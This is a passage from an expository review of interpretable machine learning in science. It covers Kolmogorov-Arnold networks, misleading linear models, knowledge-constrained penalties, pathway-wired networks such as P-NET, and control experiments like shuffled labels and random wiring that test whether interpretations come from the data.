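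The random seed can change the interpretation too. In one test, the network had to learn the relativistic mass of a moving object, m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), where m₀ is its mass at rest, v its speed and c the speed of light. The researchers supplied the ratio v/c and the quantity γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) as extra inputs, so the answer was m₀γ. One seed led to a network that used γ, while another led to a less accurate one that also used v/c. When the researchers removed each of these two inputs in turn and retrained, the error was 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ without γ and 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ without v/c, which favored γ. At low speeds, however, γ is close to 1 + ½(v/c)², so noisy measurements of slow objects might not have shown which input to prefer.

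Different seeds can also give different answers when a question has several correct ones. The researchers trained KANs to find a conserved quantity, one that stays constant over time, for an object oscillating in two dimensions. Three seeds produced the energy in one direction, the energy in the other, and the angular momentum, all of which are conserved.

A well-fitted curve may still lead to the wrong formula. For a relativistic particle, the software rated x^(1/2) slightly above the correct x^(−1/2). The researchers could reject x^(1/2) because kinetic energy must grow without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light, and only x^(−1/2) allows this.

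A large curve can also make a connection look more important than it is. The original KAN software measured a connection's importance by the size of its curve. For (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², where all four inputs matter equally, this measure ranked x₃ and x₄ above x₁ and x₂. The measure in *KAN 2.0* starts at the output and works backwards, so a connection counts as important only if later layers use its result. This measure gave all four inputs equal scores.

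The researchers state that a KAN may remain interpretable only while it is relatively small. Even if each curve is clear, their combined effect becomes harder to follow as the number of curves grows. The researchers don't give a cutoff, but one network they used to time their software had four inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units, which makes 20,500 curves. KANs also train slowly, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and *KAN 2.0* describes a continuing debate about whether they outperform ordinary networks. For now, KANs are best suited to problems that have few inputs and can probably be described by a formula, which are more common in physics than in biology.

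### When a simpler model misleads

It is tempting to assume that a simpler model is also more truthful, since its parts are easier to inspect. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, tested this with a linear model. They used real health records with 79 features per person but generated the outcome themselves, so they knew that only age and body mass index (BMI) mattered:

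log-odds of death = 1.265 × age + (1 − p) × 0.388 × BMI + p × 1.714 × BMI² + constant

Both inputs are rescaled, with BMI measured from its average, and the constant depends only on p. When p is 0, risk rises linearly with BMI. When p is 1, the relationship is U-shaped, so very thin and very heavy people are both at high risk. Lundberg and colleagues made eleven datasets with p from 0 to 1. On each, they trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty and a gradient-boosted tree model, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees.

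As p increased, the linear model gave more and more weight to the 77 irrelevant features, despite the penalty meant to remove them. The trees relied only on age and BMI throughout.

Suppose b is a person's deviation from average BMI, with values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the risk is b², or 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The best straight line through these points is flat, so a linear model gives b a weight of zero. If we add a blood marker c that is high in both thin and heavy people, with values 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, the linear model gives c a weight of about 2.1, although the risk depends only on b. Someone reading the weights would conclude that the marker matters and BMI does not.

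Measuring accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because the irrelevant features made Lundberg and colleagues' linear model slightly more accurate. A linear model that is only slightly less accurate than a more complex one may still be unsafe to interpret. On the real mortality data, the linear model ranked people by risk almost as well as the trees, scoring 0.813 against 0.821, where 1 is perfect.

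In *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science*, Vowels (2020) adapted the experiment and also found that an irrelevant variable gained weight as the relationship became more curved. Vowels describes this variable as statistically independent of the outcome. If it had also been independent of age and BMI, its weight should have stayed close to zero in a large sample, so it was probably related to one of them, as in the original experiment. When the true relationship was nearly linear, the linear model predicted better than the trees.

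These experiments are evidence against using linear models when the true relationship is curved, but not against simple models in general. The formula for the log-odds of death is a generalized additive model, so one curve for age and one for BMI could represent it exactly at every value of p. A scientist who plans to interpret a linear model can fit an additive model to the same data and compare the two. If an input loses its importance once the others can have curves, it was probably a proxy for one of them. This check can fail in cases like the blood marker example, where c² equals b² for every person, so an additive model could fit the data perfectly with a curve for either input.

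## Knowledge constraints and networks wired after known science

In the blood marker example, a curve for BMI and a curve for the marker fit the data equally well. A doctor would still prefer BMI, because it is an established risk factor. A knowledge constraint builds established findings like this into the model, so it can mislead if those findings are wrong.

A zero weight means something different under a knowledge constraint than under a complexity constraint. The lasso gives an input zero weight if the input would improve the fit too little to offset the penalty, so that zero is a result of fitting the data. A designer who follows a pathway database sets a weight to zero before training because the database lists no relation between that gene and that pathway. This zero is an assumption, and reporting it as a finding would only repeat the database.

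*From Mechanistic Models to AI Synergy* ranks built-in knowledge by how much it assumes. Governing equations assume the most and designed features the least. Network wiring falls in between because it limits which variables can interact but not how strongly.

### Penalties that favor known risk factors

When several inputs are correlated, the lasso may keep one that is merely correlated with the outcome and drop an established risk factor. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, wanted hospital models whose reasons doctors would accept. They call a linear model credible if it predicts about as well as models with other penalties and, within each group of correlated, relevant inputs, uses the known risk factors and few of the others.

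An obvious approach is to put an L2 penalty on the known factors and an L1 penalty on the rest, but this can backfire. Suppose a known factor and another input are identical in every sample, and their weights k and u have to add up to 3. If the penalty is ½k² + u, it is smallest when k = 1 and u = 2, so the unknown input gets more weight. Wang and colleagues' penalty, called expert yielded estimates or EYE, avoids this:

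EYE = U + √(U² + K²)

Here U is the sum of the absolute weights on the unknown inputs, and K² is the sum of the squared weights on the known ones. The penalty is now 3 for the weights (k, u) = (3, 0), 4.24 for (1, 2) and 6 for (0, 3), so the known factor gets all the weight. If both inputs were known factors, the penalty would be 2.12 for (1.5, 1.5) and 3 for (3, 0), so they would share the weight equally.

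Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on 143,602 hospital stays, predicting which patients would catch a *Clostridium difficile* infection. Of the 4,739 inputs, 264 corresponded to known risk factors. The researchers scored each penalty from 0 to 1 by how near the top of the model's ranking these factors came. EYE scored 0.204, and no other penalty scored above 0.033. They also measured how well each model ranked patients by risk, using AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). EYE's AUC was 0.753, compared with 0.768 for the best alternative. A model restricted to the 264 known factors reached only 0.598, so the other inputs contained useful information.

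They also gave the penalty a randomly shuffled list of "known" factors, to imitate a mistaken expert. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.748, but the ranking score fell to 0.031. When they repeated the test on data about deaths in intensive care, however, the ranking score was 0.589 with the shuffled list and 0.671 with the real one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the expert and non-expert inputs were so closely correlated that either set could predict the deaths. In such data, a credible model's agreement with the experts is not evidence that the experts are right, because the penalty is designed to produce that agreement.

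### Steering a network's average response

The EYE penalty needs one weight per input, which a deep network doesn't have. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, penalize the network's average response to an input instead. For example, suppose a network predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. To find its partial dependence on age at 28 days, one sets the age of every sample to 28, leaves the ingredients alone, and averages the predictions. Doing this for many ages gives a curve, PD(age). Training then minimizes

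(1 − λ) × average of (prediction − measured strength)² + λ × average of (PD(age) − h(age))²

Here h is the shape the curve should have. Earlier work on concrete suggested a logarithm, h(age) = φ₀ ln(age) + φ₁, and training estimates φ₀ and φ₁ along with the network's weights. With this shape, doubling the age adds 0.69φ₀ to the average strength at any age.

Claes and colleagues trained networks on 25 to 100 samples of concrete, none older than 15 days, and tested them on 706 older samples. Applying the penalty at evenly spaced ages, including ages beyond 15 days, brought the errors close to those of networks trained on concrete of all ages. The penalty helped little when they applied it only at the ages in the training data, and with the fewest samples it made the predictions worse. They found a similar pattern when predicting the pH of inland waters, which rises roughly with the logarithm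 of alkalinity.

A scientist can't present the logarithmic curve of such a network as a discovery, since the penalty produced it. But the better predictions for older concrete are evidence for the logarithm, because the training data included no such samples. The method also constrains only an average, and Claes and colleagues acknowledge that opposite effects can cancel. In the exclusive-or network, for example, the partial dependence on x₁ is flat although x₁ matters in every sample. The method also doesn't make the rest of the network any easier to interpret.

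### Turning a database into a network

A visible neural network has hidden units that stand for known entities and are connected only where a database records a relation between those entities. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviews 86 papers that build such networks. An influential early example was DCell, which predicts how well yeast grows after researchers delete some of its genes. Its wiring follows the Gene Ontology, a database that arranges the parts and processes of a cell in a hierarchy. The weight between two units is trainable if the database lists one unit's term as a child of the other's, and is otherwise fixed at zero (*Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks*).

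In practice, the designer turns the database into a mask, a table M of ones and zeros with the same shape as the table of weights W. The output of a layer is then

y = f((M ∘ W)ᵀx + b)

where ∘ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, x is the layer's input, b holds the biases and f is a nonlinear function. Suppose pathway A contains genes 1 and 2, and pathway B contains genes 2 and 3:

| Gene | Reading | Mask (A, B) | Weights (A, B) | Weights after masking |
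|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| 3 | 10 | 0, 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0, 0.3 |

With biases of zero, the sum for unit A is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the sum for unit B is −2 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 1. Gene 3 can't affect unit A however high its reading, and training can't change that, so this is a hard constraint. A second mask connects the pathways to broader processes, a third connects those to still broader ones, and so on up to the prediction.

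Unit A then summarizes the genes in pathway A. It is more flexible than the summed pathway score described earlier, because training sets the weights and can give a negative weight to a gene that shuts the pathway down. But the mask determines only which genes connect to the unit, so the pathway's name is still no evidence of grounding. If two pathways contained the same genes and belonged to the same broader process, swapping their names would change nothing in the network.

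Measurements sometimes support the names given to hidden units. Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, predicted maize flowering time from DNA using a network whose hidden units stood for individual genes. The units with the most influence on the prediction correlated strongly with the measured activity of their genes, although the network was not trained to predict those measurements. This is encouraging, but some correlation was to be expected because the researchers had connected each unit to the DNA variants already associated with its gene's activity.

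### Scoring the units

Biologists with a trained visible network usually want to know which of its hundreds or thousands of named units matter most. With DCell, they can delete a gene and see which units respond. According to *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine*, a high output from a unit suggests that the deletion strongly affects the part of the cell it represents. DCell also predicted growth about as well as an unconstrained network.

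In *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, Fortelny and Bock (2020) used networks whose hidden units stand for individual proteins and genes, and calculated each unit's importance from the weights of its connections. One network used gene activity to predict whether a T cell, a type of immune cell, had received a signal at its receptor. It reached a median AUC of 0.984, about the same as the best ordinary network, which had 151 times as many connections.

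The weights were a poor guide to importance after ordinary training, so Fortelny and Bock made three changes. They randomly switched off hidden units during training, because otherwise either of two interchangeable units could end up with most of the weight. They also randomly switched off inputs, which helped separate strongly predictive units from weakly predictive ones. Finally, they trained the network on control inputs that were all equally predictive, and used the results to correct for some proteins having more connections in the database than others.

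Even after correction, a large weight shows that a protein is useful for inferring the signal, not necessarily that it transmits the signal strongly. In the cell, the signal travels from the receptor through proteins to the genes. The network runs in the opposite direction, from the genes to the receptor, because gene activity is what researchers can measure.

### P-NET and the gene MDM4

P-NET, one of the best-known visible networks, is designed to distinguish primary prostate tumors from metastatic ones that keep growing despite treatment to lower male hormones. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues introduced it in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (2021), using data from 1,013 patients, 680 with primary and 333 with resistant cancer. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* reports that the network has 9,229 genes and 3,073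 pathways, though the original paper gives 3,007 pathways. Each gene unit receives three inputs, for mutations, extra copies and deletions of the gene. Five layers of pathways follow, wired according to the Reactome database.

The masks leave about 71,000 weights, while a fully connected network with the same units would have more than 270 million. P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93 on test patients. It performed significantly better than an ordinary network with the same number of weights when both had 500 training samples or fewer. On tumors from two other studies, it correctly classified 73% of the primary tumors and 80% of the metastatic ones.

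Although P-NET's wiring can be read directly, Elmarakeby and colleagues needed a post hoc method, DeepLIFT, to score the importance of its units. DeepLIFT compares the network's output for a patient with its output for a reference input and divides the difference among the units of a layer. If the output is 0.2 for the reference and 0.9 for the patient, the scores in each layer add up to 0.7. The researchers then summed each unit's scores across the test patients and took the absolute value, so scores of +0.3 in one patient and −0.3 in another would cancel out.

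They also adjusted for units with unusually many connections, dividing a unit's score by its number of connections if that number was more than five standard deviations above the average. If the cutoff were 30 connections, a unit with 30 would keep a score of 62, but a unit with 31 and the same score would drop to 2. The ranking depends on such choices as well as on the trained network, and other researchers have since retrained P-NET to see how far its rankings can be trusted.

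P-NET averages the predictions of all its hidden layers, including the gene layer, so a gene can influence the result without acting through any pathway. This makes the pathway scores harder to interpret.

The highest-ranked genes included several that researchers already associated with advanced prostate cancer, such as AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53. MDM4 was less expected. Its protein can block the protein made by TP53, which suppresses tumors, but researchers knew little about its role in treatment resistance. Elmarakeby and colleagues followed it up in four ways:

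- They compared the tumors and found many extra copies of MDM4 more often in resistant cancers than in primary ones.
- They reanalyzed an earlier screen of 17,255 gene constructs, in which prostate cancer cells with overactive MDM4 were more resistant to the drug enzalutamide.
- They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt MDM4 in four prostate cancer cell lines. After 12 days, cell viability was about 50–80% lower than in the controls.
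- They treated cells with a drug that inhibits the MDM4 protein. Cells with normal TP53 were more sensitive to it than cells with mutated TP53, as one would expect if MDM4 acts by blocking TP53.

The CRISPR experiment is the strongest evidence, because it changed the gene and measured the effect. It shows that these cells depend on MDM4, but not that MDM4 makes tumors spread in patients. The drug result is weaker, since the drug also inhibits the related protein MDM2. It is also unclear how much the pathway wiring helped identify MDM4. The difference in copy number was large enough to show up in a simple comparison of the two groups of tumors, so a much simpler method might have found it too.

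Elmarakeby and colleagues point out that P-NET depends on the quality of its database. Wrong entries may do less harm than missing ones. Kontolati and colleagues describe an experiment from *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* (Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues, 2026) that added false connections to such a network. With a strong enough L2 penalty, training gave the false connections negligible weights. Training cannot restore a missing connection, because the mask holds its weight at zero.

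### Geometry in a dark matter detector

A mask can also encode geometric knowledge. Some experiments search for dark matter with a tank of liquid xenon. A particle that hits a xenon atom frees electrons, which drift upward and produce a flash of light at the top. Physicists infer the horizontal position of the collision from the pattern of light on an array of sensors. *Domain-Informed Neural Networks for Interaction Localization Within Astroparticle Experiments* (Liang, Higuera and colleagues, 2022) presents a network designed for a simulated detector with 253 sensors and a radius of 67 cm.

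Nearby sensors receive the most light, so Liang and colleagues gave each unit in the first hidden layers a position on the sensor plane and connected it only to units or sensors of the previous layer within 30 cm. A shorter limit increased the errors, and a longer one added weights without improving accuracy.

A second constraint keeps every answer inside the tank. The network first computes two numbers, x and y, between −1 and 1, which define a point in a square. A fixed formula then maps the square onto a disk of radius R:

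x′ = Rx√(x² + y² − x²y²) / √(x² + y²)

y′ = Ry√(x² + y² − x²y²) / √(x² + y²)

Squaring and adding the two lines gives x′² + y′² = R²(1 − (1 − x²)(1 − y²)). Since x² and y² are below 1, the result is below R² for any weights.

The constrained network had 22,921 weights, 60% fewer than an ordinary network with 57,842, and located the flashes about equally well:

| Hidden layers | Output | Error within 60 cm of the center | Error beyond 60 cm |
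|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unlimited | 0.236 cm | 0.356 cm |
| Ordinary | Inside the tank | 0.233 cm | 0.341 cm |
| Local connections | Unlimited | 0.231 cm | 0.347 cm |
| Local connections | Inside the tank | 0.228 cm | 0.342 cm |

On the faintest signals, from single electrons, the ordinary network with unlimited output placed 2,346 of 250,000 flashes outside the tank, while the constrained network placed none. The simulation left out light reflected from the tank's wall, so real data could be harder.

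A knowledge constraint can guarantee something useful about a network without making its parts interpretable. A physicist using this network knows which sensors can affect a given hidden unit and that no answer will be physically impossible. But the unit has only a location and doesn't represent any named quantity.

### Equations with unknown terms

The term "biologically-informed neural network" has two meanings. Kontolati and colleagues use it for networks wired after genes and pathways, while other researchers use it for networks trained to satisfy a differential equation. The second kind needs no pathway database and has no units named after genes. *A review of mechanistic learning in mathematical oncology* discusses both kinds under the same name. Selby and colleagues prefer "visible" for the pathway-wired kind and say the terminology is far from standardized.

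The second kind developed from physics-informed neural networks, which add a soft constraint for a known law. *The rise of scientific machine learning* gives the simplest form, for a quantity u that changes at the rate f(u, t):

loss = (û − u)² + (dû/dt − f(û, t))²

Here û is the network's estimate of u. The first term measures the misfit to the data, and the second measures how far the estimate departs from the law. Suppose the law is that a population grows at a rate of half its size per day. If the network's estimate is 2 and rising by 0.6 per day, the rate under the law would be 1 per day, so the second term is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

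If nobody knows the growth rate, a second small network G can learn how the rate depends on population size. In the example, G(2) = 0.3 makes the second term zero. G has only one input, so a scientist can read it from a plot, like a curve in a neural additive model. But G will also adapt to errors in û. If noise in the data makes the slope 0.6 when it should be 1, G can still balance the equation, but with the wrong growth rate.

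*Biologically-informed neural networks guide mechanistic modeling from sparse experimental data* (Lagergren, Nardini and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach for wound-healing experiments. Researchers had scraped a strip out of a layer of prostate cancer cells and counted the cells at 37 positions and five time points as they filled the gap. Lagergren and colleagues assumed that cells spread and multiply, and trained one small network to learn how fast they spread at each density and another to learn how fast they multiply. A third part of the loss penalized biologically implausible curves, such as growth that speeds up as the cells become crowded. The fit still showed systematic errors, so the team added a delay. They then used the learned curves to choose ordinary formulas with interpretable parameters, which removed nearly all the remaining error.

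The true curves for those cells are unknown, so the experiment can't show whether the method found them. Crossley, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable mechanistic operator recovery with biologically-informed neural networks*, a study from the University of Oxford, used simulated data with known answers. Their general equation for a density u at position x and time t is

∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x (D(u) ∂u/∂x − uV(u)) + uG(u)

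D describes random spreading, V directed movement and G growth. Separate networks learn u and whichever of the three terms are present, and training minimizes

w_data × data misfit + w_PDE × equation misfit + w_BC × boundary misfit

The last part of the loss, which covers the boundary conditions, made little difference, but the balance between the first two, for the data and the equation, was crucial. In one test, the true diffusion term was D(u) = 3u². With w_data at 1 and w_PDE at 0.0001, the network fitted the data closely but learned the wrong D. With w_PDE at 1,000, it satisfied the equation but fitted the data poorly, and both u and D were wrong. The best results came with w_PDE between about 0.1 and 1.

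Larger networks did not reliably help, and on noisy data they were more likely to fit the noise. The learned curves were also unreliable at densities with little data. In a test with constant spreading and density-dependent movement, most network sizes gave plausible-looking estimates of u, but none recovered both terms accurately.

Because the true terms are unknown for real data, Crossley and colleagues recommend checking the learned terms by solving the equation with them and the estimated starting densities, using a standard numerical method, and comparing the solution with the data. When w_PDE was 0.0001, this solution was clearly wrong even though the network's own estimate of u fitted well. In another test, with all three terms present, the check failed where the true density was zero, and the learned movement and growth terms were least accurate near zero density.

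Terms can pass this check and still be wrong. If the density is the same everywhere, ∂u/∂x is zero and the spreading term disappears from the equation, so every D gives the same solution and passes. To learn how the cells spread, a biologist has to start with an uneven density, as in the wound-healing experiments. Crossley and colleagues also specified in advance which terms the equation contained, and they leave the problem of choosing among terms for later work.

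## Testing whether an interpretation comes from the data

Laboratory experiments supported P-NET's high ranking of MDM4, but P-NET also scored thousands of genes and pathways that Elmarakeby and colleagues did not follow up. Before using those scores, a biologist needs to know whether they come from the patients' data. They could also come from the random seed or from the shape of the pathway database. Researchers can check this without a laboratory, by changing one part of the training and seeing whether the interpretation changes as it should. A good result on each of these five controls rules out a different alternative explanation:

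| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Retrains the network on the same data from other starting weights | The result is an accident of the starting weights |
| Shuffled labels | Assigns the outcomes to samples at random and retrains | The unit would score as highly with nothing real to learn |
| Equally informative inputs | Makes every input predict the outcome perfectly and retrains | The unit scores highly only because of its position in the network |
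| Randomized wiring | Replaces the database's connections with as many random ones | Any equally sparse network would do as well |
| Synthetic data | Generates data in which the right answer is known | The method cannot find effects of this kind |

### Retraining P-NET fifty times

P-NET's published code fixes the random seeds, so everyone who runs it gets the same network and scores. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) retrained P-NET 50 times on the same patients with different seeds. The new networks predicted about as well as the original, so there was no reason to prefer the original's scores. Many units kept similar scores, but a significant number did not. In each of the two broadest pathway layers, the unit that ranked first in the original network ranked second in the retrained ones.

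DTox, a visible network that predicts whether a chemical is toxic, was much less stable. When Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained it, the correlation between two networks' scores ranged from 0.98 to −0.98. At −0.98, the units that matter most in one network are almost exactly those that matter least in the other.

They recommend averaging the scores over many retrained networks. This removes the effects of a single random seed but not those of the design, which every retrained network shares. *Reusability report* (Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues, 2023) compared P-NET with a network that uses a different database and passes information between related genes. The two were similarly accurate, but their predictions differed by at least 10% for 50 of the 102 test patients. Retraining each design 30 times did not remove the disagreement.

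### High scores with nothing to learn

Esser-Skala and Fortelny then tested whether P-NET's wiring gives some units higher scores regardless of the data. They first used a control that Fortelny and Bock had introduced for their own networks. In the input data, they assigned a mutation in every gene and extra copies of every gene to each patient with metastatic cancer, and neither to patients with primary cancer. Any gene could then predict the outcome perfectly, so only the network's structure could make one unit score higher than another. The scores still differed clearly between units, and the differences were similar in all the retrained networks.

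Next, they kept the real genetic data but randomly labeled the patients as metastatic or primary. The AUC on test patients fell to about 0.5, as expected with random labels. Yet some units again scored consistently higher than others, and the scores were about as large as with the real labels. The correlation between the scores from random and real labels was 0.48, compared with 0.25 for the equally informative inputs. A researcher who checked only for stability across seeds would have accepted the scores from random labels, even though the networks had learned nothing true about cancer.

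The scores were related to each unit's position in the network, which can be measured by reachability or betweenness. A unit's reachability is the number of units and inputs with a path leading to it, plus one for the unit itself. A P-NET gene unit has three inputs, so its reachability is 4. A pathway unit connected to 5 genes has a reachability of 21, and one connected to 200 genes has a reachability of 801, so it has far more information to draw on. Betweenness depends on how many of the shortest paths between other units pass through the unit. Both measures were strongly correlated with the scores, whether the labels were real or shuffled. P-NET's own adjustment did not prevent this because it accounts for only a unit's direct connections.

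To correct the scores, Esser-Skala and Fortelny averaged them over the retrained networks, put the real and shuffled results on a common scale, and subtracted the shuffled score from the real one. For example, a gene that scores 5 with real labels and 4.5 with shuffled ones has a corrected score of 0.5. A gene that scores 3 with real labels and 0.5 with shuffled ones has a corrected score of 2.5, so it now ranks above the first gene.

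After correction, the score was highly positive for AR, the gene for the male hormone receptor, and positive for MDM4. TP53 had a negative score, so its position in the network was enough to explain its high rank in P-NET. TP53 is still relevant to prostate cancer, since other studies had already linked it to advanced disease. When a gene is both well connected and important, subtraction may remove too much.

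They also trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers, with 717 to 1,668 samples of each. The correlations between the scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. This drop is good evidence that the wiring produced much of the similarity between the uncorrected scores. It is weaker evidence that the corrected scores are right, because scores that were pure noise would also differ from one cancer to the next.

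Few developers had run such checks. Esser-Skala and Fortelny looked at 25 published models and found that only BIOS's developers had trained their model repeatedly, and only DTox's developers had compared their model's interpretations with those from shuffled labels. DTox turned out to depend heavily on the random seed.

### Replacing real pathways with random ones

In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) suspected that pathway networks predict well because they are sparse, whether or not the pathways are real. A sparse network has fewer weights to fit, which helps when there are few samples. To test this, they kept the number of genes in each pathway but chose the genes at random. If pathway A contains genes 1 and 2 and pathway B contains genes 2 and 3, a random version might put genes 1 and 3 in A and genes 1 and 2 in B.

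They selected 20 published models. Two had no code in their repositories and three lacked usable data, which left 15 to analyze. They ran the real and random versions of each model 20 times, with a different division into training and test data each time. These are five of the results:

| Model | Prediction | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Metastatic prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
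| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | Variance explained | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | Ranking of patients by risk | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |

P-NET has a range because the researchers randomized the links from genes to pathways, the links between pathways, or both. The random versions of PathDNN, MPVNN and DeepKEGG did slightly but significantly better than the real ones. The other 12 models showed no significant difference. Some of them varied so much between runs that the test could have missed a small benefit from real pathways, but a large benefit should have appeared in at least one of the 15 models. Thirty different randomizations of five of the models gave similar average results, so the random wiring was not unusually favorable.

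The rankings of genes and other inputs also stayed fairly similar when the pathways were randomized. Of DeepKEGG's 100 most important features, 21 were known to be tumor-related when the model used real pathways and 20 when it used random ones. Both versions of PINNet gave higher scores to genes already associated with Alzheimer's disease. The rank correlation between the real and random versions was 0.4 for PASNet and 0.56 for BINN. These correlations are hard to judge without knowing how closely the rankings from two networks with the same wiring but different random seeds would agree.

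### What random wiring leaves open

These results remove one argument for trusting a pathway network, namely that it predicts well because its pathways are real. They also suggest that a biologist who only wants a list of important genes may not need a pathway database.

Whether the pathway units themselves have a meaningful interpretation is a separate question. A unit connected to random genes has no biological name to compare with a label such as "DNA repair". Caranzano and colleagues met this problem with PathCNN, whose explanations identify whole pathways instead of genes. They considered comparing it with the random version meaningless, because the random "pathways" did not correspond to anything in biology.

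Interpreting a result in terms of a pathway therefore needs separate evidence. One possible test is to replace a single pathway with a random group of the same number of genes, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and repeat this with many random groups. If "DNA repair" scores 8 and 300 of 1,000 random groups score at least 8, the score is weak evidence that DNA repair matters. If only two groups score that high, the evidence is much stronger, though it still doesn't establish grounding.

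### Studies in which real wiring did better

Pedersen and colleagues had earlier reached a different result for P-NET. They shuffled its connections, trained the real and shuffled versions from 30 seeds each, and found that the real wiring predicted significantly better. This shows that the advantage was not due to the choice of seed, but they tested every network on the same 102 patients, so it might not hold for others. Caranzano and colleagues also varied the patients, so their conclusion seems safer. The two teams also used different measures of accuracy, and Pedersen and colleagues describe preserving the total number of connections but not the size of each pathway.

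In their review, Selby and colleagues cite the result from Pedersen and colleagues as evidence that biological knowledge helps, but they also mention DrugCell, a drug-response model that performed about as well as an uninformed network of the same depth and sparsity. Selby and colleagues consider the existing randomization studies insufficient. Of the 86 papers in the review, only 22 compared their model with another biologically informed one.

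*HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline* (Vashishath, Beaver and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence in favor of real connections. Its network predicts scores on four cognitive tests from blood samples. It connects DNA variants to nearby sites of DNA methylation (chemical marks that can affect gene activity), those sites to genes, and the genes to pathways. Real connections gave lower squared errors than shuffled ones of equal sparsity, most clearly for two of the four cognitive tests, but the results for absolute error were mixed. All the final evaluations used the same 136 people with ten different seeds, so this study has the same weakness as the one by Pedersen and colleagues.

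Neuroscientists have a similar problem with networks modeled on a connectome, a map of the connections between nerve cells or brain regions. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compares the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system with four kinds of random wiring. The fly's wiring performed better than the two kinds that preserved both the total length of the connections and the mix of short and long ones, but worse than the two kinds with looser limits. These results could fairly lead an engineer to conclude that random wiring is better, or a biologist to conclude that evolution found an efficient solution within the limits of a fly's head.

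*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines an apparent advantage of fly wiring for detecting motion. The result changed substantially when the researchers no longer initialized the networks from saved weights and used random wiring that preserved each unit's number of connections. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* reports that human brain wiring had no significant advantage over random wiring on six tasks. Researchers who claim that real wiring helps should therefore state what their random wiring preserved.

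### Data with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct ranking of genes in real patients. Researchers can instead generate data for which they know the correct answer, as Crossley and colleagues did for networks that learn the terms of an equation. Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, did this for P-NET, which some of them had helped to develop.

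In the first simulation, some genes had different averages in the two classes of samples. Others had the same average in both classes but rose and fell together in only one of them. With 10,000 samples, P-NET could classify well from these correlations alone. With 1,000 samples, about the size of the original prostate cancer dataset, making the correlations stronger mostly did not change its accuracy. P-NET may therefore have missed effects in the original data that depend on combinations of genes.

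P-NET also relied less on the correlations when it had an easier signal. In one setting with 10,000 samples, it recovered 80% of the genes that differed only in their correlations, but only 60% when other genes had very different averages in the two classes. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a gene is irrelevant, even in a dataset large enough to reveal its effect.

For the second simulation, Miller and colleagues took real tumor mutations, randomly divided the patients into two groups, and made one gene mutate more often in one group. Whenever P-NET predicted better than chance, it ranked that gene first. When its predictions were near chance, the ranks were misleading, because even when the groups didn't differ, the chosen gene ranked higher if it was mutated more often overall. This may also explain part of the scores under shuffled labels, since shuffling the labels doesn't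 change how often each gene is mutated.

The warning applies to one of their own findings. When they trained P-NET on inherited DNA variants alone, it ranked first BRCA2, a gene with a known link to metastatic prostate cancer, but it predicted poorly, so that rank should count for little. Their other result for BRCA2 is more convincing because P-NET predicted well both with and without the inherited variants. When they added these variants to the tumor data, the gene rose from 388th to 78th of 4,854, although P-NET did not become more accurate.

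Synthetic data can also test individual connections. Nordenstorm and colleagues added false connections to a network of cell signals, and one of their datasets had known weights. Networks that suppressed the false connections more strongly tended to have weights closer to the true ones, but the correlation was modest (0.38 in absolute value). The test was also easier than one on real cells, because the same kind of network had generated the data. On the larger of their two real datasets, training did not suppress the false connections at the two weaker L2 penalties, and one of those penalties gave the best predictions. A researcher who chose the penalty for accuracy alone could therefore end up with a network that relies on false connections.

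### Standards for reporting an interpretation

Researchers have begun to propose what a paper should report when it interprets a model. Li, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, do so for virtual cells, which are computer models that predict how a cell responds to changes such as a drug or a disabled gene. The template from Quinn and colleagues documents a model's design, whereas these standards concern the claims that researchers make from it. At a minimum, authors should state:

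- what they are explaining
- the level of the explanation, such as single genes, learned representations, pathways or responses to an intervention
- how stable the explanation is across seeds or datasets
- what outside evidence they compared it with

Authors who say that a model has found the genes driving a process should, where possible, check the result against experiments that alter those genes or against a different kind of measurement. Authors who say that it has recovered a pathway should specify the pathway and how they scored the recovery. Authors whose explanation is purely post hoc should acknowledge that limitation.

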